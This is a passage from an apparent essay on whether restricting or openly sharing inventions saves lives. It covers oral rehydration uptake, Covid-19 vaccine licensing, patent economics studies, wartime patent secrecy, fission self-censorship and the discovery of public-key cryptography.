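RAND's *An Affordable Diarrhea Treatment Could Save Thousands of Children's Lives* (2024) reports that 86 percent of providers knew that ORS was the right treatment, so ignorance was not the main problem. But they believed that only 18 percent of their patients wanted it. In a survey of families, ORS was the most popular treatment, but only 16 percent of families had told the provider what they wanted. Wagner and colleagues estimate that this misunderstanding explains 42 percent of the cases in which providers failed to prescribe ORS, while shortages explain 6 percent and profit 5 percent, which leaves almost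 half unexplained.

An earlier survey suggests that the providers were partly right. *Treatment of diarrhea in young children* (Zwisler, Simpson and Moodley, 2013) found that 62 percent of Indian caregivers ranked antibiotics as the strongest medicine for diarrhoea, while only 23 percent ranked ORS first. Parents may want ORS and still believe that antibiotics are stronger, or their views may have changed in the decade between the surveys. Either way, the free recipe did not lead people to ask for ORS, just as putting seat belts in every car did not lead drivers to wear them.

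### Permission and know-how for Covid-19 vaccines

A mother can make oral rehydration solution in her kitchen, but making a vaccine requires a specialised factory, trained staff and regulatory approval. Some of the companies and governments that tried to widen access to Covid-19 vaccines shared far more of what a new manufacturer needed than others did.

| Arrangement | What other makers received | Result |
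|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca's licence to the Serum Institute, June 2020 | Permission, know-how and starting materials | More than 1.7 billion doses used in India alone |
| Moderna's promise, October 2020 | Permission only | No copy on sale |
| South African mRNA programme, June 2021 | Training and shared research, without Moderna's help | Laboratory batches by February 2022, but no vaccine on the market as 2026 began |
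| Corbevax, authorised December 2021 | An unpatented vaccine and help in making it | More than 70 million doses used in India |
| WTO waiver, June 2022 | Permission, if their government granted it | No reported use |

AstraZeneca, which had the rights to Oxford University's vaccine, agreed on 4 June 2020 to let the Serum Institute of India make a billion doses for low- and middle-income countries. Serum was already the world's largest vaccine maker by number of doses. AstraZeneca taught it the process, and Serum began production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. India authorised Serum's version in January 2021. This voluntary licence to a chosen company produced by far the most vaccine of the five arrangements, although it was legally the least open.

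Moderna announced on 8 October 2020 that it would not enforce its Covid-19 patents against makers of pandemic vaccines while the pandemic continued. Its vaccine carries genetic instructions, in the form of messenger RNA (mRNA), inside tiny droplets of fat. A new maker had to learn how to produce the RNA, form droplets of a consistent size and test each batch. Moderna did not offer to teach outsiders, so they would have had to work out these steps without its help. Regulators would also have wanted evidence that a copy worked, because small changes in the process can alter a vaccine.

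The promise also had an uncertain end date, so a company deciding in 2020 whether to build a factory could not have known how long it would be safe from patent lawsuits. In March 2022 Moderna replaced the promise with a permanent but narrower one, which covered only vaccines made for 92 low- and middle-income countries. That August Moderna sued Pfizer and BioNTech, the makers of the other main mRNA vaccine, for infringing its patents.

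The South African programme tested how far a maker could get without the inventor's help. In June 2021 the World Health Organization chose Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, to develop an mRNA process and teach it to manufacturers in other countries. By February 2022 Afrigen's scientists had made a laboratory version of Moderna's vaccine from published information. Moderna's promise helped by reducing the risk of a lawsuit. But making laboratory batches is far easier than running clinical trials and producing millions of doses, and demand for Covid-19 vaccines collapsed before Afrigen could do either. The programme's partners turned to vaccines against other diseases, and the programme may still be useful in a future pandemic.

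Corbevax avoided many of these difficulties. Researchers at Texas Children's Hospital and Baylor College of Medicine designed it and did not patent it. They made its protein in yeast, a method that vaccine makers in several developing countries already knew from hepatitis B vaccine. The Indian company Biological E worked with them, ran trials and built up production. But the researchers depended largely on donations, and India authorised the vaccine only on 28 December 2021, by which time the country had given more than 1.4 billion doses of other vaccines. Corbevax went mainly to children aged 12 to 14, who were at low risk of dying from Covid-19.

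### The waiver and the timing of supply

India and South Africa asked the WTO in October 2020 to suspend its rules on patents, trade secrets and some other rights for Covid-19 products. The United States backed a waiver for vaccines in May 2021, while the European Union and several other governments resisted. Ministers adopted a much narrower decision on 17 June 2022. For five years, it lets developing countries authorise production of patented Covid-19 vaccines without the owner's consent and export them more freely than ordinary compulsory licences allow. It does not oblige companies to share know-how.

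By then the shortage was over. Serum had stopped making its AstraZeneca vaccine in December 2021 with about 200 million doses unsold. The South African company Aspen obtained a licence in March 2022 to sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under its own brand in Africa, but received no orders in the following months. These cases show that the waiver governments agreed on could hardly have saved anyone in the first 18 months of vaccination, when most of the avoidable deaths occurred, but they do not show that an earlier waiver would have failed.

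### How many deaths wider sharing could have prevented

Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths in 185 countries and estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021. They estimated that about 157,000 more people would have survived if every country had vaccinated 20 percent of its population, the target set by COVAX, the international programme that bought vaccines for poorer countries. If every country had reached the World Health Organization's target of 40 percent, about 599,000 more people would have survived.

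*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic* (Moore and colleagues, 2022) instead simulates dividing the available doses more equally among 152 countries. In the model, this prevents 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, or as many as 3.8 million if rich countries also keep restrictions in place for longer to protect people who are vaccinated later as a result.

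The larger estimate depends on a second policy as well as on sharing. Both models rely on uncertain estimates of infections and deaths in countries that tested few people, and both assume that poorer countries could have delivered the extra doses, which was not always true. In spring 2021 the Democratic Republic of Congo gave back about 1.3 million of the 1.7 million doses it had received from COVAX because it could not use them before they expired.

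None of these numbers measures the harm done by patents. Moore and colleagues modelled moving existing doses between countries, which governments could have done without changing any patent. Estimating the effect of a waiver would require knowing how many additional doses it would have produced and when, and nobody has a reliable figure for either.

### Patents, materials and export bans

Campaigners for the waiver argued that many more companies could have made vaccines. In December 2021 Achal Prabhala and Alain Alsalhani listed 120 manufacturers in Asia, Africa and Latin America that they judged capable of producing mRNA vaccines. Most would still have needed someone to teach them the process, so the list is better evidence for sharing know-how than for a waiver alone. Patents still mattered indirectly, since a company that holds both the patents and the know-how can decide whom to teach.

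The companies replied that the main constraint was materials. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, wrote in May 2021 that its vaccine needed 280 components from 86 suppliers in 19 countries, and that new makers would compete for them without adding to supply. He had an interest in keeping competitors out, but the shortages were real. In April 2021, Serum's chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, had publicly asked President Biden to lift restrictions on exports of American raw materials.

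With enough help, a factory could start making a new vaccine quickly. BioNTech bought a plant in Marburg, Germany, in autumn 2020 and had European approval to make its vaccine there by March 2021. The plant already had experienced staff and suitable equipment, so a company without them would have taken longer. Still, this example suggests that if Moderna or BioNTech had begun training capable outside manufacturers in mid-2020, some could have supplied doses during 2021. A waiver could not have forced Moderna or BioNTech to provide that training. Governments had more influence in 2020, when they were paying for research and ordering doses in advance, and could have made training other manufacturers a condition of that funding.

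Export bans had the most immediate effect. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government kept most of Serum's vaccine for its own population, delaying up to 90 million doses that COVAX had expected by the end of April. Shipments to COVAX resumed only in November. Serum had the licence, the know-how and a working factory, but COVAX relied on it for most of its early supply, and no other maker could replace those doses.

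## Whether exclusive rights and secrecy produce more inventions

Moderna had been in business for ten years when it sold its first product, a Covid-19 vaccine. The American government paid for much of that vaccine's development, but private investors had covered the company's earlier losses because they expected it to have exclusive rights to whatever it invented. If any rival could have copied a successful mRNA product at once, many of those investors would have put their money elsewhere, and the world might have had one fewer vaccine in 2020.

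A company pays for research and trials before it sells anything, and most candidate drugs fail. A rival that copies only the successes avoids paying for the research, trials and failures, so it can charge less. The first company may then never recover its money, and other companies may not try to develop new drugs. Wider access today can therefore lead to deaths later, because nobody developed the drugs those patients needed. These deaths can go unnoticed because they are much harder to estimate than deaths among patients who cannot afford a patented drug.

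Drug companies behave as though this argument is correct. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) point out in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* that companies pay close attention to how long a patent will protect sales in their investment models. But Budish, Roin and Williams also write that economists have found remarkably little evidence that stronger patents lead to more research.

### When an expensive drug pays for the next one

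Suppose drug A could save 1,000 lives a year. Its patent lets the owner charge a price that excludes 40 percent of patients for ten years, after which generics reach everyone. As a result, 400 more people die each year, or 4,000 in total. The profits pay for drug B, which treats another disease. Drug B could also save 1,000 lives a year and is sold on the same terms, so its patent leads to another 4,000 deaths. Without patents, both drugs would be cheap from the start, but B would arrive later, when a university or government found the money to develop it.

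Each year of delay to B results in 1,000 deaths. The two patents cause 8,000 deaths, so they must bring B forward by eight years to prevent as many deaths as they cause. If they bring it forward by only five years, they cause 3,000 more deaths than they prevent, and if they bring it forward by 15 years, they save 7,000 lives overall.

The balance also depends on how many patients the price excludes. If only 10 percent go without, the patents lead to 2,000 deaths, and bringing B forward by just two years makes up for them. Poor countries contribute little to a company's profits, so it can exclude fewer patients by charging high prices in rich countries and licensing generics in poor ones, as Gilead did with lenacapavir.

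The example counts a life saved in 20 years the same as one saved now. It also assumes that the profits from A pay for something equally useful, but a company might spend them on advertising or on a slightly different version of A. The hardest number to find is how much sooner B arrives. Williams (2017), in *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?*, divides the problem into whether stronger patents lead to more new inventions, whether patents on existing inventions hold back later ones, and whether publishing the descriptions in patents helps other researchers.

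### Countries without patent laws

Counting patents cannot show how much people would invent without them. Moser (2003), in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, instead counted exhibits in the catalogues of the 1851 London and 1876 Philadelphia world's fairs. National committees chose entries for novelty and usefulness, whether or not the exhibits were patented, and rejected more than two-thirds of applicants. Moser's main comparison covers about 18,000 exhibits from northern Europe. Switzerland had no patent law at the time of either fair. Denmark had almost no patent protection in 1851, and the Netherlands abolished patents in 1869.

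Switzerland sent 110 exhibits per million inhabitants to London, second only to Belgium's 117. Denmark sent 37, the median. Switzerland also won the third-most top medals per head, so its high exhibit count was not due to trivial inventions.

The absence of patents seems to have influenced what people invented. About a quarter of Swiss and Danish exhibits in 1851 were scientific instruments, compared with at most a seventh elsewhere. Food processing rose from 11 percent of Dutch exhibits in 1851 to 37 percent in 1876. Secrecy protected inventions well in both industries. Twelve experts tried and failed to reconstruct a Swiss inventor's watch springs. In the Netherlands, the Van den Bergh company developed a better-tasting margarine and kept the recipe secret. Its rival Jurgens still could not copy it in 1905.

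These results show that a country could be inventive without patents, but they cannot rule out a moderate benefit from having them. The countries without patents were few and small, and they exhibited fewer inventions in total. This difference disappears only when Moser adjusts for population. These countries could also copy foreign inventions without paying, which works less well if every country does it. Watchmakers in 1851 also did not have to pay for years of clinical trials before selling their products, as drug companies do today.

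### Which diseases attract research

A drug company usually files for its 20-year patent long before it can sell the drug, so a longer trial leaves it fewer years of patent-protected sales. Budish and colleagues compare two trials of prostate cancer treatments. The trial in patients whose cancer had spread took three years, while the trial in patients with early cancer took 18, because those patients lived much longer. If a company had filed for a patent as each trial began, it would have had 17 years of protected sales after the short trial and two after the long one. A private company paid for the short trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

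The same pattern appears in their records of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011:

| Patients or purpose | Number of trials |
|---|---|
| Cancer that has returned | 17,679 |
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | 11,923 |
| Cancer that has spread nearby | 10,404 |
| Cancer that has not spread | 6,083 |
| Preventing cancer | Fewer than 500 |

Budish and colleagues looked at cancers for which regulators accept a quicker measure of success than survival. In those cancers, longer survival did not go with fewer trials, which suggests that the length of trials was deterring research on early cancers, rather than a lack of scientific opportunities. Companies also avoided slow projects more than public funders did. The researchers estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because long trials deterred research.

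That estimate depends on how much the missing research would have improved survival, which is hard to know. The study also cannot separate the effect of patents from that of managers who want quick results. Its findings still support part of the incentive argument, because companies did less research when they had less time to profit from it. In this case, longer exclusive rights might save lives. One reform the researchers analyse would start the patent term when a drug goes on sale.

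A longer patent does not help when patients cannot pay enough to cover the cost of developing a drug. OHE (2011), a health economics research group, distinguishes "global" diseases, which also have a large market in rich countries, from "neglected" ones, which mostly affect poor countries. If a million people with a neglected disease can each pay $5 a year above the cost of making the drug, 12 years of exclusive sales would bring in $60 million toward development, which usually costs hundreds of millions.

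The TRIPS Agreement made it possible to test this, because countries adopted drug patents at different times and have different diseases. Kyle and McGahan (2012), in *Pharmaceutical Investments Before and After TRIPS*, found that patent protection in wealthy countries was associated with more research. Research on the diseases that most affect developing countries did not increase after those countries introduced patents. Many of these laws took effect only around 2005, so the study could have missed a slow response. But if the finding is right, drug patents in the poorest countries raise prices there without increasing research into the treatments those countries need most.

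Even a product that is slow to develop and easy to copy may not need a patent. Moser's *Patents and Innovation in Economic History* describes rose breeding after the United States introduced patents on some plants in 1930. A new rose can take 12 years to develop, fewer than one seedling in a thousand succeeds commercially, and a competitor can reproduce the rose from a stolen cutting. Yet breeders patented fewer than 20 percent of the new roses they registered, and American breeders created fewer new roses after 1931 than before. The Depression and the war may have contributed to the decline, so this is weak evidence that the patents did harm, but it is hard to see any benefit from them.

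### German patents in American hands

Exclusive rights can also slow invention, because researchers build on one another's work. During the First World War the American government confiscated German-owned patents, including more than 4,500 on chemicals. From 1919 it licensed 727 of these to American companies.

*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry with at least one licensed patent to about 6,900 without any. After licensing began, American inventors received 20 to 25 percent more patents in the affected fields than the comparison would predict. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no such increase. American companies chose which patents to license and might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway, but further tests suggested that this choice, if anything, made the estimate too low.

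The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, partly because the patents left out some of the necessary know-how. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia could not make a gout drug by following the confiscated patents. The German company BASF had omitted essential details of its process for making ammonia from its patent application, and American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce it.

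Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that compulsory licensing of German companies' American patents was associated with 28 percent more invention in Germany. Some of the additional patents were less valuable, perhaps filed to obstruct the new competitors, but high-value patents also rose by 17 percent, according to Moser's review. One explanation is that German companies could no longer rely on their old inventions and had to produce new ones.

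These studies are good evidence that licensing existing patents can speed up later inventions. They are weaker evidence of what happens when companies expect to lose their patents. The German firms had done the original research before the war and could regard the confiscation as a one-off. Companies might respond differently if a government regularly licensed every successful drug against its owner's wishes.

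### Two studies of human genes

In the 1990s the publicly funded Human Genome Project began to read the full sequence of human DNA, and from 1996 it posted its results online within a day. A private company, Celera, started its own effort in 1999 and published a draft in 2001. Celera restricted access to its data by contract until the public project had sequenced the same genes, which it did by 2003. Academics could use Celera's data free for non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. Celera was selling early access to data that would later be public, much as an AI developer sells early access to capabilities when it expects open-weight models to catch up.

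Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, followed the 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced at first. By 2009, companies and laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3 percent of them, compared with 5.4 percent of other genes sequenced in the same year. This comparison exaggerates the harm because the public project had first targeted genes of known medical importance. Williams also studied how research on each gene changed once it became free to use, and compared Celera genes released in 2002 with those released in 2003. She found that the restriction reduced later research and products by 20 to 30 percent. The genes released in 2003 seemed to stay about a year behind those released in 2002.

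Williams does not conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 but moved its target to 2003 after Celera announced its plans. Celera's restriction could directly have taken away at most two years of research on each of 1,682 genes, or 3,364 gene-years in total. That equals about seven weeks for each of the other 26,200 known genes. If competition from Celera led to those genes being sequenced more than seven weeks earlier on average, it added more research time than the contracts took away. This rough calculation treats all genes as equally useful, and nobody knows how much of the acceleration was due to Celera. A buyout of Celera's rights could have kept the faster sequencing and avoided the restriction.

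Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams later reached a different result for gene patents in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019). They compared genes in successful American patent applications with genes in refused ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so an application's success depends partly on luck. With both methods, they found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or products.

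The most likely reason for the difference is that a gene patent publishes the sequence, while Celera's customers had to sign a contract to get the data for commercial work. Many academic researchers ignored gene patents, and the owners rarely sued them. Some individual patents may still have blocked research without this showing in the average.

Even a patent-sharing arrangement can discourage invention if it leaves out competitors. In 1856 four American sewing-machine companies formed a patent pool. Members paid $5 per machine to use the combined patents, while outsiders paid $15. Moser's review reports that patenting fell after the pool began and recovered after it ended in 1877, and that improvements in sewing speed followed the same pattern. Outsiders focused on an inferior type of machine that avoided the pool's patents. The Medicines Patent Pool is less likely to have this effect, because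 it licenses generic makers that mostly do not compete with the patent owners in research.

### Publishing applications sooner

A patent system can reduce secrecy without weakening exclusive rights. The American patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, which took about three and a half years in 2000. A change in the law required it to publish most applications after 18 months, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change, warning that it would harm inventors and reduce the flow of inventions.

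*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) tested that prediction on 316,563 American applications, each with a European application for the same invention. Europe had required publication after 18 months all along, so the European applications show what would have happened without the new law. After the change, later patents cited the American applications 14.7 percent more often, and the first citations came about a quarter sooner. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that companies learned earlier when a rival was ahead and duplicated less work.

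Research spending did not fall either. The law most affected companies whose applications had previously stayed secret the longest, and a company with roughly 16 months' more exposure to the change raised its spending by 4 percent. Citations are an imperfect measure of learning, but the spending figures also contradict the laureates' warning. Automatic publication still has opponents in Congress. Representative Thomas Massie's House bill, the *Restoring America's Leadership in Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), includes a section that would end it.

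Patents may also spread knowledge by replacing secrecy. Moser (2010), in *Do Patents Weaken the Localization of Innovations?*, found that American chemical inventions became less geographically concentrated after chemists began to patent more of them.

### Why industries differ

Inventors depend on patents most when anyone who buys the product can work out how to make it. In the mid-nineteenth century, rivals could not analyse a dye well enough to copy it, so chemists relied on secrecy. Better methods of analysis later removed that protection. According to Moser's review, American exhibitors had patented none of their chemical inventions at the 1851 fair, 5 percent at the 1876 fair, and about 20 percent at the 1893 and 1915 fairs. For manufacturing machinery, which had always been easy to copy, the share stayed between 44 and 49 percent.

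Most modern industries, like the Swiss watchmakers and unlike the drug companies, don't rely mainly on patents to protect their inventions. In a 1994 survey of 1,478 American manufacturers, cited in Moser (2003), secrecy was the most common form of protection in 17 of 33 industries, and patents were the most common in two. Companies also relied on being first to market. Weakening patents would have little effect on invention in these industries, although it might lead companies to keep more secrets.

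Exclusive rights are unusually valuable for drugs because trials cost far more than the chemistry and must succeed before any sales begin, while a generic maker can usually copy a simple pill from published information. A vaccine that is hard to make is better protected from copying even without a patent, as Moderna found when it promised not to enforce its own patents. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for products that are expensive to test and cheap to copy, and weakest for tools and data that many other researchers need.

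### Inventors who could afford to be generous

Most of the inventors behind the famous giveaways had another source of income, so these cases may not show that life-saving inventions can do without exclusive rights. Volvo earned its money from cars, and a reputation for safety helped to sell them. The Toronto scientists who discovered insulin worked in a university. A charity paid for Salk's vaccine research, while the British and American governments and the Rockefeller Foundation supported penicillin. Jenner had only his medical practice, and he lost money until Parliament rewarded him.

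Some of these cases also involved restriction. For example, Eli Lilly might have spent less on insulin production without its year of exclusive rights. The giveaways are good evidence that free access can work when somebody else has paid for the research, but they provide little evidence about inventions that had no such funder.

People also remember giveaways because they succeeded. It would be hard to find historical records of a useful device that its inventor published but no manufacturer made, or of a drug that a university scientist discovered, declined to patent and could not persuade any company to test. Including such failures would make open release look less effective.

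The well-known cases of restriction are also unusual. The forceps and the early HIV drugs are notorious because people died while others had the remedy. Most patents matter to very few people. Moser (2003) cites estimates that only 5 to 20 percent of twentieth-century patents led to a useful product, and that owners kept only about 10 percent of European patents in force for their full term in the second half of the nineteenth century. A fair sample would include these little-used patents, along with the successful drugs that patents paid for, which people rarely think of as patent cases. The studies of world's fairs, cancer trials and genes are more reliable than the famous cases because the researchers did not choose their examples by how they turned out.

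### Other ways to pay for research

Kyle and McGahan suggested in *Investments in Pharmaceuticals Before and After TRIPS* (2009), an earlier version of their study, that other incentives may suit the diseases of the poorest countries better than patents. A funder can pay for research before anyone knows whether it will work, reward the inventor afterwards, or promise in advance to buy the product.

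Public grants fund research upfront. They suit work that is too slow or too unprofitable for companies, and the funder can insist that the results be free to use. Budish and colleagues found that all six drugs that American regulators had approved to prevent cancer either relied on publicly funded trials or could be tested with a quicker measure of success than survival. But officials have to choose which projects to support, and the public pays for the failures.

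With a prize, the funder pays only for success. The winner can give up exclusive rights, so patients pay little more than the cost of production. But the funder has to describe the goal in advance and judge fairly whether someone has reached it. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. John Harrison built a watch that kept time well enough on its first sea trial in 1761 and 1762, but he disputed the result with the judges for years and received his last payment in 1773.

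An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product at a set price if somebody develops one that meets set standards. The largest test so far was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion. A company that joined received $7 a dose for the first part of its supply and agreed to charge poor countries no more than $3.50 a dose afterwards. The higher initial price was meant to repay the cost of building factories, and the cap prevented companies from raising the price once countries depended on the vaccine.

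Kremer, who designed the patent auction, reviewed the results with Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Three vaccines had qualified, more than 150 million children had received one, and an estimated 700,000 lives had been saved. Donors had committed about $2,100 per life saved, not counting the base price of each dose.

Like Volvo's figure of a million survivors, the 700,000 counts all the lives the vaccines saved, though poor countries would have bought some of the vaccines without the commitment. A better measure of the commitment's effect is to compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, which reached poor countries at about the same time without such a commitment. Kremer and colleagues found that coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average about five years faster for the pneumococcal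 vaccine. The two vaccines differed in other ways, so the commitment may not explain the whole gap.

Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, which supplied nearly all of these doses, already had vaccines in late development in 2009. The experiment therefore shows that a guaranteed market can get companies to build factories and supply poor countries sooner, but not that it can produce an invention nobody has begun to work on. Donors who wanted such an invention would have to set a price years ahead without knowing what the research would cost, and companies would have to trust them to pay.

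## Government secrecy and knowledge that can do harm

Most of the inventors and companies described so far restricted their work to earn money or to control its quality. Governments and scientists have also withheld knowledge because an enemy or a criminal might use it to hurt people, or a careless laboratory might cause harm by accident. The wartime limits on publishing penicillin production methods were one example. This kind of secrecy can save lives, but it also keeps knowledge from people who would have used it well.

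### Secret patent applications in wartime

In July 1940 Congress let the US patent office order inventors to keep their applications secret if disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". Inventors under such an order could not tell anyone about the invention, and they had no patent because the office stopped examining the application. From 1941 anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Inventors could not appeal, but they could offer the invention to the government and seek payment if the office eventually granted a patent.

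The wartime procedure for reviewing patent applications favoured secrecy, as Gross explains in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022). Patent examiners passed sensitive applications to reviewers from four wartime agencies. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift it, which took two to six months. The patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, on roughly one in 25 applications. They covered radar, codes, synthetic rubber and fuel production, most of which also had civilian uses. On 30 November 1945 the office cancelled nearly all the orders. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

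The reviewers had picked out the important inventions to keep secret, so Gross could not isolate the effect of secrecy by comparing them with other inventions. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. He used the mass cancellation of secrecy orders, which meant that an application from 1940 could spend five years in secrecy, while one from 1945 spent only months. For each filing year, he measured the gap between secret patents and open ones in the same field, then checked how the gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

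Longer secrecy was associated with less follow-on invention. Among companies without war research contracts, secret patents from 1945, which were kept secret for less time, were nearly 15 percent more likely to attract a later citation than those from 1940, after allowing for the trend among open patents. Patents from war contractors showed no such difference, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. The difference appeared in citing patents filed three or four years after the secret one and then faded. Inventors seem to have lost a few years of work on these ideas, but they did not abandon them permanently.

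Companies with a larger share of their applications under secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without a government customer. These companies may have kept inventing without patents, but Gross thinks they probably cut research, because large companies would have been more likely to switch to trade secrets.

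The orders also delayed sales. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical maker, for technical terms that first appeared in wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents were in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no clear difference.

Secrecy orders kept the inventions out of print. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents suddenly became more common in books and other patents in 1945. Other wartime security rules contributed to this pattern, and word counts cannot show whether German or Japanese engineers would have gained anything from the inventions. Gross could therefore measure some of the harm secrecy did, but not how many lives it may have saved.

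Congress made the system permanent in 1951, adding yearly reviews and a right of appeal. The patent office has since used it sparingly, issuing 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015.

### Physicists try to keep fission secret

Scientists sometimes censor themselves even when no law requires it. In December 1938, researchers in Germany discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, these could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power an electricity plant or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to New York, had feared such a reaction for years. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share their results privately instead of publishing them.

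Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the debate from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard with "Nuts!" He thought a bomb unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he would cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions on publication. Weeks passed without a cable, and Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

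Fermi and Szilard had made the same discovery, and in March they asked the *Physical Review* to hold back their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington agreed.

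Joliot refused because his team expected nuclear power long before any bomb and needed credit for its discoveries to raise money. The French also doubted that every laboratory would honour such an unusual pact, which as far as they knew only two refugees supported. They assumed that German and Soviet physicists already understood the importance of chain reactions. An American press release had wrongly credited the Washington laboratory with their discovery, so they believed the secret was already out.

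On 22 April French physicists published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to their government about it, and a British physicist decided to warn his own. The plan to keep such results secret failed because it needed every capable laboratory to take part, and one refused.

A second attempt succeeded in 1940. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit told authors that he expected to publish their work eventually, with its original date. Within a few weeks of his letters, American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive fission results, without any order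 from the government. Weart dates Breit's proposal to around the start of June, while the official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), dates it to April.

Conditions had changed since 1939. British, French and German scientists had stopped publishing on fission when war broke out, so Americans who kept quiet were less likely to lose credit to them. Germany was defeating France, which won over physicists who had opposed secrecy. Breit also needed to persuade only a few editors rather than every laboratory.

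Secrecy may have hindered the German nuclear programme. In spring 1940 a colleague persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement incorrectly, gave up on carbon and turned to a scarce material that they never obtained enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is speculative, because even with a working reactor Germany would still have been a long way from a bomb.

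The secrecy also alerted a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov. In 1940 he and a colleague had reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium can split without a neutron striking it. In early 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, looked through foreign journals for responses. He found none, although the science bookseller Ptak writes that the paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists. The well-known American physicists had also stopped publishing on fission. Flerov concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. The Soviet government started one within a year, but it also had reports from spies in Britain, so it is unclear how much the letter mattered.

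### A code that two countries discovered

Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. With older codes, the sender and recipient had to share a key in advance, and distributing keys was a heavy burden for armed forces. In the newer method, the recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message and keeps secret a second key that unlocks it.

A related technique lets two people agree on a secret number even if someone overhears everything they send. Suppose Alice and Bob openly choose the numbers 2 and 11.

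1. Alice secretly picks 3 and calculates 2³ = 8. Bob secretly picks 4 and calculates 2⁴ = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11.
2. Alice sends Bob the 8, and Bob sends Alice the 5.
3. Alice calculates 5³ = 125, and Bob calculates 8⁴ = 4,096. Both numbers leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, so their shared secret is 4.

An eavesdropper could break this example by trying every power of 2. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, no ordinary computer can try them all in a useful time.

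James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ proved in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, later devised the number exchange above. GCHQ kept all of this secret. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis explains that most scientists gain by publishing first, while cryptographers gain most by telling potential adversaries as little as possible.

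In 1976 two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, independently published the number exchange. A year later, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) rediscovered Cocks's method, now called RSA after their initials. GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work until 1997.

GCHQ gained little from being first. Cocks says in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that the agency shared his idea with its allies but decided, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive to use. Schneier writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) that the first military device to use public-key cryptography came only in the 1980s. He argues that the British missed the technique's significance because soldiers get their keys through the chain of command and rarely need to communicate securely with strangers. Ellis's account begins with the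 problem of managing keys, so Schneier seems wrong to say that the British did not see public-key cryptography as a solution to it. But he is probably right that they did not think of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message.

The open discovery has benefited almost everyone who uses the internet. In *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the history centre of the US National Security Agency (NSA), Bomgardner describes the number exchange as the basis for billions of secure banking and commercial transactions. But the MIT researchers patented their method, according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, so publication did not immediately make it free for everyone.

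Intelligence agencies lost an advantage. An NSA mathematician warned in 1979 that better commercial codes would make work harder for the agency's analysts. Bomgardner writes that the agency still continued to succeed, but outsiders cannot check what it failed to intercept or whether anyone died as a result.

GCHQ's secrecy probably did the public little harm, because outsiders had the main ideas by 1977 and computers were then too slow for those ideas to be widely used. If Diffie and Hellman had also worked for an intelligence agency, the public might have waited much longer.

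### The bird-flu papers

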